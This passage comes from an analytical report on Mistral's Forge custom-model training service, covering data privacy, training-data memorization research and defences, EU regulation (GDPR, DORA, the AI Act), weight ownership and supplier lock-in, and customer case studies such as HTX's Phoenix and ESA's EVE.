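| What leaves the building | Usage figures and support requests | The training data, which goes to the cloud company | The training data, which goes to Mistral and possibly its subcontractors |
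| Who maintains the system | The customer | The customer and the cloud company | Mistral |

Customers that run training on their own machines get the most privacy but have the most work to do. Under Mistral's terms for this option (Mistral AI, 2026), the customer is solely responsible for configuring the computers and fixing any problems with them. Customers whose licences limit usage must report their usage every quarter. Mistral may also audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice and access to the customer's premises and computer systems. These terms don't mention Forge by name, and large customers usually negotiate their own terms from this starting point.

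In a private cloud, the cloud company holds the data. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which cover products bought through partners (cloud companies and resellers), bar Mistral from accessing customer data unless the customer includes it in a support request that the partner passes on. Mistral watermarks the weights it supplies so that it can trace a leaked copy, and says the watermark doesn't let it use the copy or read the data. It can suspend a customer that doesn't pay, breaks the terms or creates a risk of harm.

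When training runs on Mistral's computers, the customer depends on Mistral's promises about how it will use the data. Under Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), Mistral may process personal data to provide, test and debug its products. It may also train its own models on the data unless the customer has opted out or the product is opted out by default. The addendum doesn't specify the default for Forge, so the customer should get it in writing. If a user clicks "thumbs up" or "thumbs down", Mistral may train on that exchange. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, a machine-made summary of contract changes, since August 2026 an opt-out chosen for other products has not covered experimental and preview models.

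Customers running a model on Mistral's computers can choose Europe or the US. Mistral AI says processing stays in the chosen region, apart from limited transfers to subcontractors. That promise covers the use of finished models, so a Forge customer would need to ask separately where training takes place.

### When Mistral's scientists join the team

Salamanca told VentureBeat that when customers train on their own clusters, "we don't see anything of it". This is plausible as a description of the software, because Mistral doesn't need a copy of the documents if the customer's staff run Forge on their own machines.

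But Mistral also sells the help of its scientists, who need access to data to do their work. *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap* describes embedded engineers who clean data and build evaluations. An engineer has to read two contradictory pump bulletins to work out which is current, and look at the model's mistakes to find out why it fails. Some of Mistral's employees will therefore read the customer's documents in these projects, even though no file has to reach Mistral's servers.

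The customer can control how Mistral's scientists use its data by giving them accounts on its own computers, logging what they open, blocking copying and having them develop the data-cleaning software on a redacted sample. But it can't stop them from remembering what they learn. A scientist who discovers the best data mixture for one chip company may later work for one of that company's competitors, so the contract should specify which lessons Mistral may reuse.

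### How much a model repeats

Even if no outsider reads the training data, the finished model can reveal some of that data to its users. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured this in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each between 1 and 50 times. They trained four small models with LoRA, then gave each model the text before a planted item and asked it to fill in the rest.

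Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16% of the items that appeared 5 times, 64% of those that appeared 10 times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. To check that repetition was the cause, the team trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 items at different frequencies. It revealed none of them after 1 appearance, 36% after 5 and 90% after 10.

The experiment made extraction fairly easy. The attacker knew the exact words before each item, the training included a task of picking out personal data, and the models went through the dataset three times, so they trained 30 times on an item that appeared 10 times. But an employee who has seen half of a form letter might also know the words before a phone number, and the pump firm's employees are the people most likely to use its model. Larger models may behave differently.

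Frequency is less useful for predicting leaks from real records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) counted how often personal details occurred in its training data and found that the count poorly predicted which ones a model revealed. The two findings are compatible, because in real data the wording around a detail and the language it is written in vary along with the frequency. A firm therefore can't assume that a detail is safe because it occurs only once or twice.

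Training a model for longer than necessary makes it memorize more of its data. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that memorization kept rising long after the loss on unseen text had reached its minimum. It was also higher with small datasets and high learning rates. Stopping at the minimum prevented much of this memorization, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details such as phone numbers.

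### Reducing the risk

The easiest remedy is to remove sensitive text before training. The firm should do this before it generates synthetic data, because the methods described earlier rewrite each fact many times. If one of those facts is a customer's phone number, the repetition will make it easy to extract from the model. Software finds phone numbers fairly reliably, but it can easily miss a planned acquisition described in ordinary sentences. Deduplication is an easy way to remove repeated passages, but it won't remove a phone number that appears in twenty different letters.

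Filters can also check the model's answers. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) point out that such a filter can't tell whether an answer came from a document the user is allowed to read. They instead propose a strict rule that only people allowed to read every training document may use the model.

Under this rule, the firm has to choose between training a model on more documents and letting more people use it. Suppose all 1,000 of the pump firm's employees may read the same 200,000 documents, and the 300 service staff may read another 50,000. The firm can train one model on 200,000 documents for everyone or one on 250,000 for the service staff. Microsoft's method favours the option with the most permitted pairs of user and document. Here that is the first, with 200 million pairs against 75 million, though the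 service staff might get more value from the second. Training both doubles the work, and if an employee moves to another department, the firm has to check whether that person may still use each model.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. The software caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models:

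Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and recovered none of the planted items in 9,600 tests, but the models became much less accurate. The table shows the models' accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Repetitions at which it first revealed at least half the items | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, differential privacy |
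|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached at 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The formal guarantee is also weaker than the result suggests. With ε = 5, one record can make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely. If the same phone number appears in 50 records, the factor becomes e²⁵⁰, which is no protection. Differential privacy in pre-training doesn't protect the data a customer adds later. Google pre-trained VaultGemma with it, but after ordinary fine-tuning the model revealed 46% of the items that appeared 50 times.

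Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a cheaper method. They split the data in half and train a reference model on one half. While the main model trains on the other half, the software penalizes it for being much more confident about a token than the reference model is:

L = −ln p_θ + w × max(0, ln p_θ − ln p_ref − t)

Here w is the strength of the penalty and t is the margin allowed before it applies. Both models can learn how a fault report is written, but only the main model was trained on a particular customer's number, so the penalty mostly affects such details. In tests on student essays and medical cases, the penalty reduced memorization almost to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of accuracy. Differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning in the same tests. However, the new method requires a second model and has no comparable formal guarantee.

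For most firms, the sensible approach is to train on text that all the model's users may read and leave confidential facts to retrieval.

### EU rules on personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when training text contains information about identifiable people, such as technicians named in fault reports. Under Mistral's addendum, the customer is normally the controller, which decides how and why to use the data, and Mistral is the processor, which follows the customer's instructions. The customer must therefore find a legal basis for the training. If it collected the names to arrange repairs, it must also consider whether training is compatible with that purpose.

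The finished model may contain personal data too. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Llama model in the experiment by Noor and colleagues would probably fail that test.

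If a model fails, a person's request for erasure may cover the model's weights as well as the original files. In its addendum, Mistral promises to delete or return personal data after the contract ends, and says the data will be inaccessible after 30 days. The addendum doesn't mention data that a model has memorized.

### EU rules for banks' technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts and to include certain terms in those contracts, with stricter terms for services that support critical or important functions. Even when a bank runs Forge on its own machines, these rules probably still apply if Mistral provides continuing support.

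Mistral's standard terms would need changes for a critical function:

- DORA calls for broad rights to inspect the supplier. Mistral's data addendum allows one on-site audit a year, at 90 days' notice, and only if documents haven't satisfied the customer.
- The supplier must cooperate with certain security tests. The partner terms forbid customers to carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks, on Mistral's products.
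- The bank needs enough time to move to another supplier. Under the partner terms, a customer must destroy its copies, including customized models, within seven days of the contract ending.
- The supplier must give advance notice before it changes where it processes data. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA*, reported that Mistral had added the US to the places where Google Cloud could process personal data for it. At the same time, Mistral limited its promised notices to the addition or replacement of subcontractors.

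A bank can negotiate all of these, and Mistral has presumably done so before, since HSBC is a customer.

### The AI Act and the one-third rule

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses of AI. The provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A firm that trains Small 4 on confidential documents would be reluctant to publish such a summary.

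A company that customizes a model will rarely have to meet the EU AI Act's obligations for model providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Freshfields, a law firm, says that a company that doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure should use a threshold of one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for models the Act classes as posing systemic risk. This is guidance, and the EU's courts could interpret the Act differently.

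Mistral hasn't published the compute it used for Small 4. If it trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example, the original run took 3.6 × 10²³ operations and the limit is 1.2 × 10²³. Continued pre-training on ten million documents takes 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.3% of the limit. With the fallback figure, the limit is 3.3 × 10²² and the same run uses about 1% of that. The company would have to train on more than 900 billion tokens to exceed even this lower limit.

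Using synthetic data brings a customer closer to the compute limit, because the Act counts the computing used to generate it. The pump firm's hypothetical 43 billion synthetic tokens would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations to generate and train on, about a quarter of the fallback limit.

It is less clear who counts as the provider when Mistral's scientists do the training. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says that further development by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. However, Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) state that Mistral isn't the provider of anything that results from a modification "by or on behalf of Customer". A contract can't override the Act, so the provider's identity would depend on who actually directed the work. Most customers will be too far below the limit for this to matter.

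A company that trains a model from scratch can't use the one-third rule. The example run of 3.6 × 10²³ operations exceeds the threshold of 10²³ that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model. The company would normally be its provider if it sold the model, though the Act makes an exception for some purely internal uses.

The rules for high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants, can apply however little computing the customer uses. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one takes on a provider's duties. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that most duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment did little except delay the obligations, so buyers should expect to face much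 the same ones in a year.

### What a European supplier changes

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require a cloud or communications company under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. The sales argument for Mistral is that US authorities would find it harder to get data from a French company.

Mistral's French headquarters may offer some protection from US demands for data on its own computers, but jurisdiction doesn't depend only on where a company is based. Mistral does business in the US and offers processing there, so a US court might claim authority over it. American subcontractors such as Google Cloud are clearly under US jurisdiction. The GDPR restricts transfers made solely to obey a foreign order, so a supplier that receives such an order could have to break either EU law or the foreign law.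 French authorities can also demand data from Mistral, which may matter to customers outside France.

A customer that uses an American company's private cloud loses most of this advantage. Encrypting stored files helps if the customer keeps the keys, but ordinary training software has to decrypt the text to use it.

The supplier's nationality matters much less when training runs on the customer's own machines, because the supplier has no data to hand over. A bank that trained an American open-weight model such as Llama in its own data centre would have almost the same protection. In *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?*, Patience (2026) calls sovereignty necessary but not sufficient, and notes that OpenAI, Google and AWS also offer some isolation of customers' data. However, Salamanca says some customers need to train on their own premises, which rules out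 cloud-only services.

### A bank

Suppose a European bank wants to train a model to draft credit reports on business borrowers, using 400,000 of its old reports. The bank runs Forge in its own data centre, so the data is stored there. Mistral's scientists use the bank's user accounts to work on a sample with the names removed, and the bank's staff run the training on the full set.

The bank first excludes reports that contain inside information, such as a borrower's secret plan to buy a competitor. Otherwise the model might reveal the plan to a trader who isn't allowed to know it. The bank then replaces the names and account numbers of borrowers and their directors with placeholders, because a company that has borrowed for twenty years could appear in twenty reports. The model learns how the bank writes and reasons about credit. It gets the current borrower's figures from a database that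 checks the user's permissions.

If lending depends on the model, the bank will probably treat the model as supporting a critical function under DORA. It should negotiate audit and exit terms before training starts, while it can still choose another supplier. The AI Act's high-risk category for credit covers assessments of people, so reports on companies may fall outside it. If the bank later uses the model to score applicants for personal loans, it should plan for the high-risk duties that start in December 2027.

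### A defence laboratory with no outside network

Suppose a European defence laboratory keeps its secret work on computers that are not connected to any outside network. Staff would have to bring in the weights, the software and every update on physical media. The licence check, documentation and error reporting would have to work offline.

Mistral AI's *Cloudera and Mistral Partner for Sovereign Enterprise AI* says customers can run finished models in fully disconnected environments, but it says only that they can train in "controlled environments", which might not be fully disconnected. The laboratory should ask for a complete training run on a disconnected test system before it signs a contract.

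Mistral's scientists would need security clearance and have to work on site. If a run failed, they couldn't send the log to colleagues in Paris until the laboratory had checked it for secrets. Mistral would almost certainly have to give up its standard right to audit the customer's premises and computers, and someone would have to physically carry any usage reports off the site.

The model should be classified at least as highly as the most secret document used to train it. If two projects must not share information, they need separate models, even if everyone involved has the same level of clearance. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence. A US order couldn't make Mistral hand over data it doesn't have. Mistral couldn't switch off the model remotely, but it could stop supplying updates. The laboratory would then need its own staff to maintain and retrain the model.

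## Owning a model and depending on a supplier

The defence laboratory could go on using its model after Mistral stopped supplying updates, but only if its contract let it keep the weights. Mistral sells Forge partly on the idea that customers own their AI instead of renting it. Lawyers still disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights at all, so it is more useful to ask what the customer can do with the model:

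- hold a copy of the weights
- run them without Mistral
- train them further with other tools or another supplier
- sell the model, or a product that includes it
- keep it after the contract ends

A customer may be able to do only some of these. For example, the pump firm might have the weights on its own servers but still have to delete them when it stops paying.

### Mistral's public terms

On its product page, *Forge*, Mistral AI promises models without "cloud lock-in". A customer that runs the model on its own computers necessarily holds a copy during the contract. The page doesn't cover who owns the weights or what happens to them afterwards.

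The partner terms described earlier are the best public guide to those questions, though a customer that buys Forge directly may get different terms. Under the partner terms, Mistral AI keeps ownership of its products, and the customer owns whatever it develops to customize them. But when the contract ends, the customer has to destroy the customized model, which combines the two, even though it owns what it contributed.

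With LoRA, the two parts are easy to separate. In the formula W′ = W + BA, the firm would presumably own the adapter, B and A, while W is Mistral's. If the base model was Small 4, the firm could later apply the adapter to the publicly downloadable copy, which is under Apache 2.0, unless its contract forbade this. Full training changes the weights throughout and produces no separate adapter. The firm could subtract the original weights from the new ones and keep the difference, but the terms don't settle whether the firm owns that difference. Mistral AI tells API users in its help pages that they own their inputs and outputs, but this doesn't resolve the question because the partner terms exclude weights from "output".

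The partner terms let a customer build a model into its own products but require Mistral's written consent to distribute it as a standalone product. The pump firm could include its model in a diagnosis service, but it couldn't sell the model itself to another manufacturer without that consent. It also couldn't transfer its rights under the terms, so if it sold its service division, the buyer would need its own agreement with Mistral.

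A customer can also lose its rights because of events outside its control. The partner terms terminate automatically if Mistral's agreement with the cloud company ends, and the customer must then destroy the model, even if it has paid every bill. Mistral can discontinue a product with six months' notice. Its November 2025 terms also let it withdraw any model that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, if it decides that the risk has become unacceptable.

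If a customer uses its own machines, Mistral AI can still audit it for a year after the contract ends. If Mistral AI finds unauthorized copies, it can charge for them or require the customer to destroy them. These terms don't specify whether a custom model counts as authorized after the contract ends. The customer's rights also depend on the base model's licence. For instance, a customer that breaches Mistral AI's research licence can lose the right to every model it derived from the original.

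Before paying for training, the pump firm should therefore get written permission to download the final weights, train them with other software and use them indefinitely. This permission should take priority over Mistral's standard terms, which can change. According to ConductAtlas, a customer could once object to a material change in the Commercial Terms and keep the old version for up to 12 months. Since 25 September 2026, it has had to accept most changes or stop using the products. The Commercial Terms also exclude refunds and warranties and cap Mistral's liability at the last 12 months' fees, so a customer on these terms isn't entitled to a refund just because its custom model turns out worse than the base model.

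### The right to leave under EU law

The EU Data Act gives customers of cloud services the right to switch suppliers. The contract can require at most two months' notice, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and must list all the data and digital assets customers can take with them.

Mistral's switching terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *EU Data Act Switching and Deletion Rights*, cover only EU customers that use Mistral's own infrastructure. They don't apply if the contract ended because the customer broke it. Until 12 January 2027, Mistral may charge €1,000 plus €180 an hour, according to ConductAtlas, so a move that took Mistral's staff 20 hours would cost €4,600. From that date the EU Data Act bans switching charges, though Mondaq, a legal publisher, notes that suppliers can still charge penalties for ending a contract early.

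It is unclear whether a customer can take its custom weights. The Act lets a supplier withhold its intellectual property and trade secrets, and a custom model contains a great deal that came from Mistral. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms* (2026) records that Mistral has added separate lists of exportable and non-exportable assets, and a section on the customer's responsibilities for custom models. A customer should check which list its weights are on before training.

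Mistral also accepts no liability for data that is lost or proves incompatible during a switch, according to ConductAtlas. The pump firm should load the weights on the new system and run all its tests before letting Mistral delete the original copy.

### Rival services

Forge has an advantage over cloud-only services for customers that must train on their own premises, but where a model is trained doesn't determine where the customer can use it.

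Amazon's Nova Forge lets customers train versions of Amazon's Nova models. Amazon doesn't release the weights, and the custom versions run only on its cloud. Microsoft offers a similar arrangement for OpenAI's GPT models, and Google does for its Gemini models. Both also let customers tune some open-weight models, and customers can generally export the results.

Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker trains LoRA adapters for open-weight models. The customer writes the training program, Tinker runs it on the lab's chips, and the customer can download the adapter. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, launched a service also called Forge in the autumn (CoreWeave, 2026). It offers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for open models, and runs the customer's weights on chips the customer chooses. CoreWeave advertises it as open to any model, framework or cloud.

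| Service | Hold the weights | Run or retrain them elsewhere | Sell the result | Keep it after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Forge | Yes, on the customer's own machines | Can run on-premises; retraining depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Amazon Nova Forge | No | No | Only in a product that runs the model on Amazon's cloud | No |
| Microsoft and Google, closed models | No | No | Only in a product that runs the model on their clouds | No |
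| Microsoft and Google, open models | Usually | Usually | If the base model's licence allows it | Usually |
| Tinker | Yes, as an adapter | Yes, with the same base model | If the base model's licence allows it | Yes |
| CoreWeave Forge | Probably | Probably | If the base model's licence allows it | Probably |
| Free open-source tools | Yes | Yes | If the base model's licence allows it | Yes |

A customer's freedom depends more on whether the base model is open than on which company does the training. A customer that tunes an open model on an American cloud may have more freedom than one that signs Mistral's partner terms. A team that uses free tools, such as Unsloth's, has the most freedom but has to find the right settings and solve problems itself. For a company with little experience of training, Mistral's help may well be worth more than the extra freedom.

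### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI let developers upload examples and train versions of its models through its website and API. On 7 May 2026 it announced that it was closing this self-serve service in stages, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out:

- From 7 May 2026, organizations that had never used fine-tuning could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train new ones.
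- From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can't train new ones either.

Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model. By April, OpenAI had scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026. It recommended newer base models as replacements, but these don't include the customer's training.

Until 6 January, active customers can still train a replacement on any newer model the service supports. After that, a customer whose base model retires will have to do without tuning or move to another supplier. The customer can take its training examples but not the tuned weights, because OpenAI never let customers download them. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

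OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform, where developers built tests for their models, to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and close on 30 November. A company that kept both its tuned model and its tests with OpenAI therefore had to rebuild the tests just when it needed them to compare replacements.

tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain*, a blog post about the upkeep of tuned models, gives OpenAI's reason for the closure: newer models follow instructions so well that a good prompt is now cheaper and faster for most of what customers used fine-tuning for. A customer who quoted OpenAI's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, suspected that it wanted to save money. Both explanations could be true. Better prompting replaces training in formats and tone much more easily than training in a private programming language.

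The closure helps Mistral's argument that companies shouldn't depend on closed models. But Mistral has also retired, or at least stopped supporting, its own hosted fine-tuning service. The guides to the service, Mistral AI's *Fine-tuning* and *Text & Vision Fine-tuning*, now carry a notice that it is deprecated and "no longer actively supported", but give no shutdown date. They explain how to use a tuned model through Mistral's API and how to delete it, but not how to download it. Anyone who still relies on such a model is in much the same position as OpenAI's customers, with less information about when the service will end.

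### When a hosted model changes

Salamanca told VentureBeat about companies that had built products on closed models and whose systems crashed when a new version wrote longer answers. This can easily happen when software expects a short answer in a fixed format. If the pump firm's ordering system reads the first line of each answer as a part number, a new version that starts with a polite introduction will break it.

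Customers can avoid many of these surprises by choosing a dated version instead of a name that always points to the latest one, but only until the supplier retires that version. OpenAI released one version of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and plans to shut it down on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but previews can disappear after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons.

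A company that holds its own weights, with the right to keep using them, doesn't have this problem. The model stays the same until the company changes it, so a bank could repeat last year's credit report with last year's model if a regulator asked. A company that only worries about sudden changes could get the same stability without any training by downloading an open-weight base model from any developer, such as Small 4.

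### The owner's work

Gartner's *Mistral Forge Matters, but Complete Control Over Models Comes at a Cost* (2026) warns that customers who want this much control also take on more work in maintaining and governing their models, and need the staff to do it.

As part of that work, the pump firm has to protect the weights, which may reveal its confidential documents. Mistral's terms for customers' own machines require the firm to report any suspected leak immediately. Mistral can then ask for reasonable steps, at the firm's expense, to limit the damage. The firm also has to update the software that runs the model and check after each update that the answers are still right.

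The other part is keeping up with better models. The blog post compares a custom model to a private copy of an open-source program. Changing the copy is easy, but each time the original improves, you have to redo your changes or do without the improvements. The post puts the cost of running and maintaining a tuned model at 15–30% on top of direct training costs, but it cites only "industry estimates", which is too weak a source for a buyer to budget with.

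Moving a LoRA adapter to a new base model is usually harder than copying a change from one version of a program to the next, because B and A contain corrections to one particular W. If the new model's matrices are a different size, the adapter doesn't fit. Even if the sizes match, the numbers in the new matrices mean different things. Researchers are working on ways to transfer adapters, but for now a new base model normally requires a new training run.

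### Depending on Forge

A Forge customer can stop depending on OpenAI but come to depend on Mistral instead. Even if the pump firm has the weights, it might not know how to produce the next version. Mistral's scientists may have chosen the data mixture, the learning rate and the scoring rules, and the only record of which documents were used in each training run may be in Forge.

The firm can reduce this risk by keeping the following outside Forge, in ordinary file formats:

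- the cleaned documents and the synthetic text
- the example requests, preference pairs and scoring programs
- the settings and results of every run, including the failed ones
- the test questions
- the exact base model

The firm's own staff should also complete at least one training run while Mistral's scientists are still there to help. This will slow the project, and Mistral has little commercial reason to suggest it. At the launch, Salamanca said no competitor sold embedded scientists as part of a training platform. CoreWeave now offers embedded engineers for physical AI, such as robots, but a replacement for Mistral's team would have to learn the firm's project from the beginning.

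Forge may still train only Mistral's models, which would make the firm dependent on Mistral for its base model too. If another developer releases a much better open model, the firm may have to leave Forge to train it.

### A new base model after a year

Suppose the pump firm finishes a custom version of Small 4, and a year later Mistral releases a better base model of about the same size. The firm's technicians ask 10,000 questions a month. Both models can search the manuals, and the firm tests them on 400 questions that its engineers wrote.

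A year ago, the original Small 4 got 70% right, and training on the firm's data raised this to 85%. The new base model gets 82% without that training. To estimate what training would add, the firm trains a LoRA adapter for the new model on part of its data. Based on the result, it expects about 88% from a full project. These scores are invented, but a gain of this kind from a new base model is realistic, since Small 4 did about as well on a military test as an older Mistral model with specialist training.

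| Option | Correct answers | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old custom model | 85% | Maintaining and securing it |
| Switch to the new base model, untrained | 82% | Changing and testing the prompts |
| Train the new base model | 88% | About €48,000, plus maintenance |

The €48,000 pays two engineers €800 a day each for six weeks. They have to convert the data to the new model's format, find good settings, run the tests and try the model with a few technicians. Renting chips would add only about $3,000 to $4,000, even if the firm trained on 43 billion tokens of synthetic text as in the earlier example, because it already has the text. Any fee for Forge would be extra.

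Training the new model would give the firm 3,600 more correct answers a year than keeping the old one, at a cost of about €13 each. If a wrong answer costs €20 on average, because some lead to a second visit, the project pays for itself within a year. If a wrong answer usually wastes only €4 of a technician's time, the project doesn't pay for itself in that time, and the old custom model's three-point lead over the untrained new one is worth €14,400 a year. The firm should then keep the old model only if its extra upkeep costs less than that.

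tianpan.co recommends a similar calculation based on what it calls residual lift, the old tuned model's lead over the new untuned one. This lead is three points here, and it tells the firm whether to keep the old model. It doesn't tell the firm whether to train the new one. For that, the firm needs the trial, which suggests that training would still add six points. The blog post also argues that residual lift shrinks with every release. That is likely for general skills such as following a format, but a new base model has still never seen the firm's private bulletins.

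With 400 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a three-point lead could be chance. More questions would help, as would having an engineer review the ones where the models disagree. Some old questions may also need new answers, for example if the firm has raised its approval limit.

Most of last year's work is still useful. The cleaned manuals, the example orders and the checks for missing approvals don't depend on the base model. The preference pairs are less valuable, because they correct mistakes that the new model may not make. If a sample shows that the new model makes fewer errors, the firm might have it rewrite some of the synthetic text.

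The firm can take its time with this because the old model still works and the firm can keep running it if the contract allows. With a hosted model, the supplier decides when to retire it. According to tianpan.co, Microsoft's Azure guarantees generally available models for at least 12 months but may give as little as 60 days' notice before retiring one. Six weeks of retraining would take 42 of those days, leaving 18 to choose a new base model and move every technician to it.

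## What customers have built, and how good the evidence is

In *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control*, Mistral AI claims more than 100 custom models in production but doesn't list them or give results. Detailed test results are public for three: Phoenix in Singapore, the European Space Agency's EVE, and Apollo, a model for Ancient Greek.

### Which projects used Forge?

Most of the projects Mistral presents as examples began before it launched Forge in March 2026. They are still relevant, because Forge packages software that Mistral's scientists were already using. But Mistral's researchers worked on all three models with published results, so those results don't show what a customer could achieve with the software alone.

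Mistral AI's *Bringing customers to the frontier* listed 42 customer stories in September 2026. Only the entries for DSO and HTX mentioned Forge, but both projects began before Forge launched. HTX's project began in March 2025.

| Project | Connection to Forge | Training | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTX's Phoenix | Mistral names Forge | Continued pre-training and post-training | Detailed |
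| DSO's language model | Mistral names Forge | Very probably from scratch | A claim without figures |
| Hedge fund's model | Named in a launch interview | Reinforcement learning | None |
| Ericsson's code translator | Launch partner; project began earlier | Adaptation of Codestral | None |
| Apollo | Probably the manuscript project from the launch interview; began earlier | Further training on filling gaps | Detailed |
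| EVE | ESA is a launch partner; project began earlier | Fine-tuning and online DPO | Detailed |
| ASML | Launch partner | Not disclosed | One figure, not attributed to Forge |
| Samsung, TotalEnergies | None shown | None shown | None for a custom model |

### Phoenix: a model for Singapore's public-safety agencies

*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (Ray et al., 2026) describes how HTX and Mistral adapted Mistral Medium 3.1, a 123-billion-parameter model. They continued its pre-training on 1 trillion tokens, then used another 250 billion to let it handle longer inputs. Just over half of the text in the first stage was multilingual, covering 12 languages. The team repeated important sources, such as Singapore's legislation, up to four times, and included some of the original training data to limit forgetting.

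The model then went through supervised fine-tuning, a further round of training on Singaporean material, and online DPO. To prepare that material, local annotators rewrote image captions, so that "playground" might become "Toa Payoh Dragon Playground". Language models also wrote questions and answers from official documents, and a filter discarded answers that departed from the source.

By the rule of thumb used earlier, the two pre-training stages took 6 × (1.23 × 10¹¹) × (1.25 × 10¹²) = 9.2 × 10²³ operations. On rented H100s, that would be about 640,000 chip-hours, or $1.8–2.3 million, though HTX used a cluster of newer Nvidia chips on its own premises. The two stages took more than twice as much computing as the earlier example of training a mid-sized model from scratch, so continued pre-training isn't always cheap.

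The team wrote four tests about Singapore and compared Phoenix with five open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The "before" column shows scores for a version that had already gone through continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Phoenix before the Singaporean material | Final Phoenix | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of Singapore | 72.1 | 75.1 | 67.2 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
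| Government and policy | 83.7 | 92.7 | 80.1 (Qwen 3.5) |
| Law | 76.7 | 86.4 | 61.4 (Qwen 3.5) |
| Public-safety knowledge | 85.0 | 90.8 | 88.9 (Nemotron 3 Super) |

Phoenix leads by a wide margin in law but only a small one in public safety, HTX's own field. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which anyone can download, scored slightly higher than Phoenix on questions about the police (91.5% against 91.0%) and clearly higher on questions about the prison service (90.1% against 87.3%).

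The report gives no score on these tests for the unmodified Medium 3.1, so readers can't tell how much the whole project improved the model. It also omits the leading closed models. HTX couldn't use those on its disconnected computers, but it could have tested them on questions about public laws and policies.

The most important omission is retrieval. None of the models could look anything up, because Phoenix runs on computers without internet access. Mistral AI's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026) argues that the critical knowledge therefore has to be in the weights. That doesn't follow, because HTX could store Singapore's statutes on the same disconnected network and let the model search them there.

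In another of the team's tests, models had to reproduce Singaporean statutes word for word from memory. Phoenix scored 0.62 on a measure of shared words that ignores their order, while a stored copy of the statute would score 1. Ray and colleagues argue that a model needs accurate knowledge in its weights even when it has retrieval. That is plausible, since combining training with retrieval worked best in Han and colleagues' experiments, but the HTX team didn't test it.

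The effects on the model's other abilities were mixed. After supervised fine-tuning, its score for translating English into Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages, had risen from 27.7 to 36.8 on the standard BLEU scale. Its score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, had fallen from 73.8% to 66.1%.

Mistral AI says HTX now uses the Phoenix models internally, and quotes HTX's chief AI officer, Ang Chee Wee, as saying the partnership has greatly improved officers' productivity. Neither organization has published figures for time saved or errors avoided.

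### EVE: the European Space Agency's Earth science assistant

EVE (Earth Virtual Expert) answers questions about Earth science and satellite observation. According to ESA Φ-lab's *EVE*, the lab funded the project, and Pi School, an Italian AI organization, built the system with Mistral and Imperative Space.

In *EVE*, Atrio, Lopez and colleagues (2026) started from Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters. They collected 5.3 billion tokens of scientific text, 4.2 billion of them open-access and the rest from the publisher Wiley. They used it to generate about 21 billion tokens of synthetic text, then trained the model on a filtered subset of the synthetic text, mixed with general data. They then averaged the weights from ten training runs and applied online direct preference optimization (DPO).

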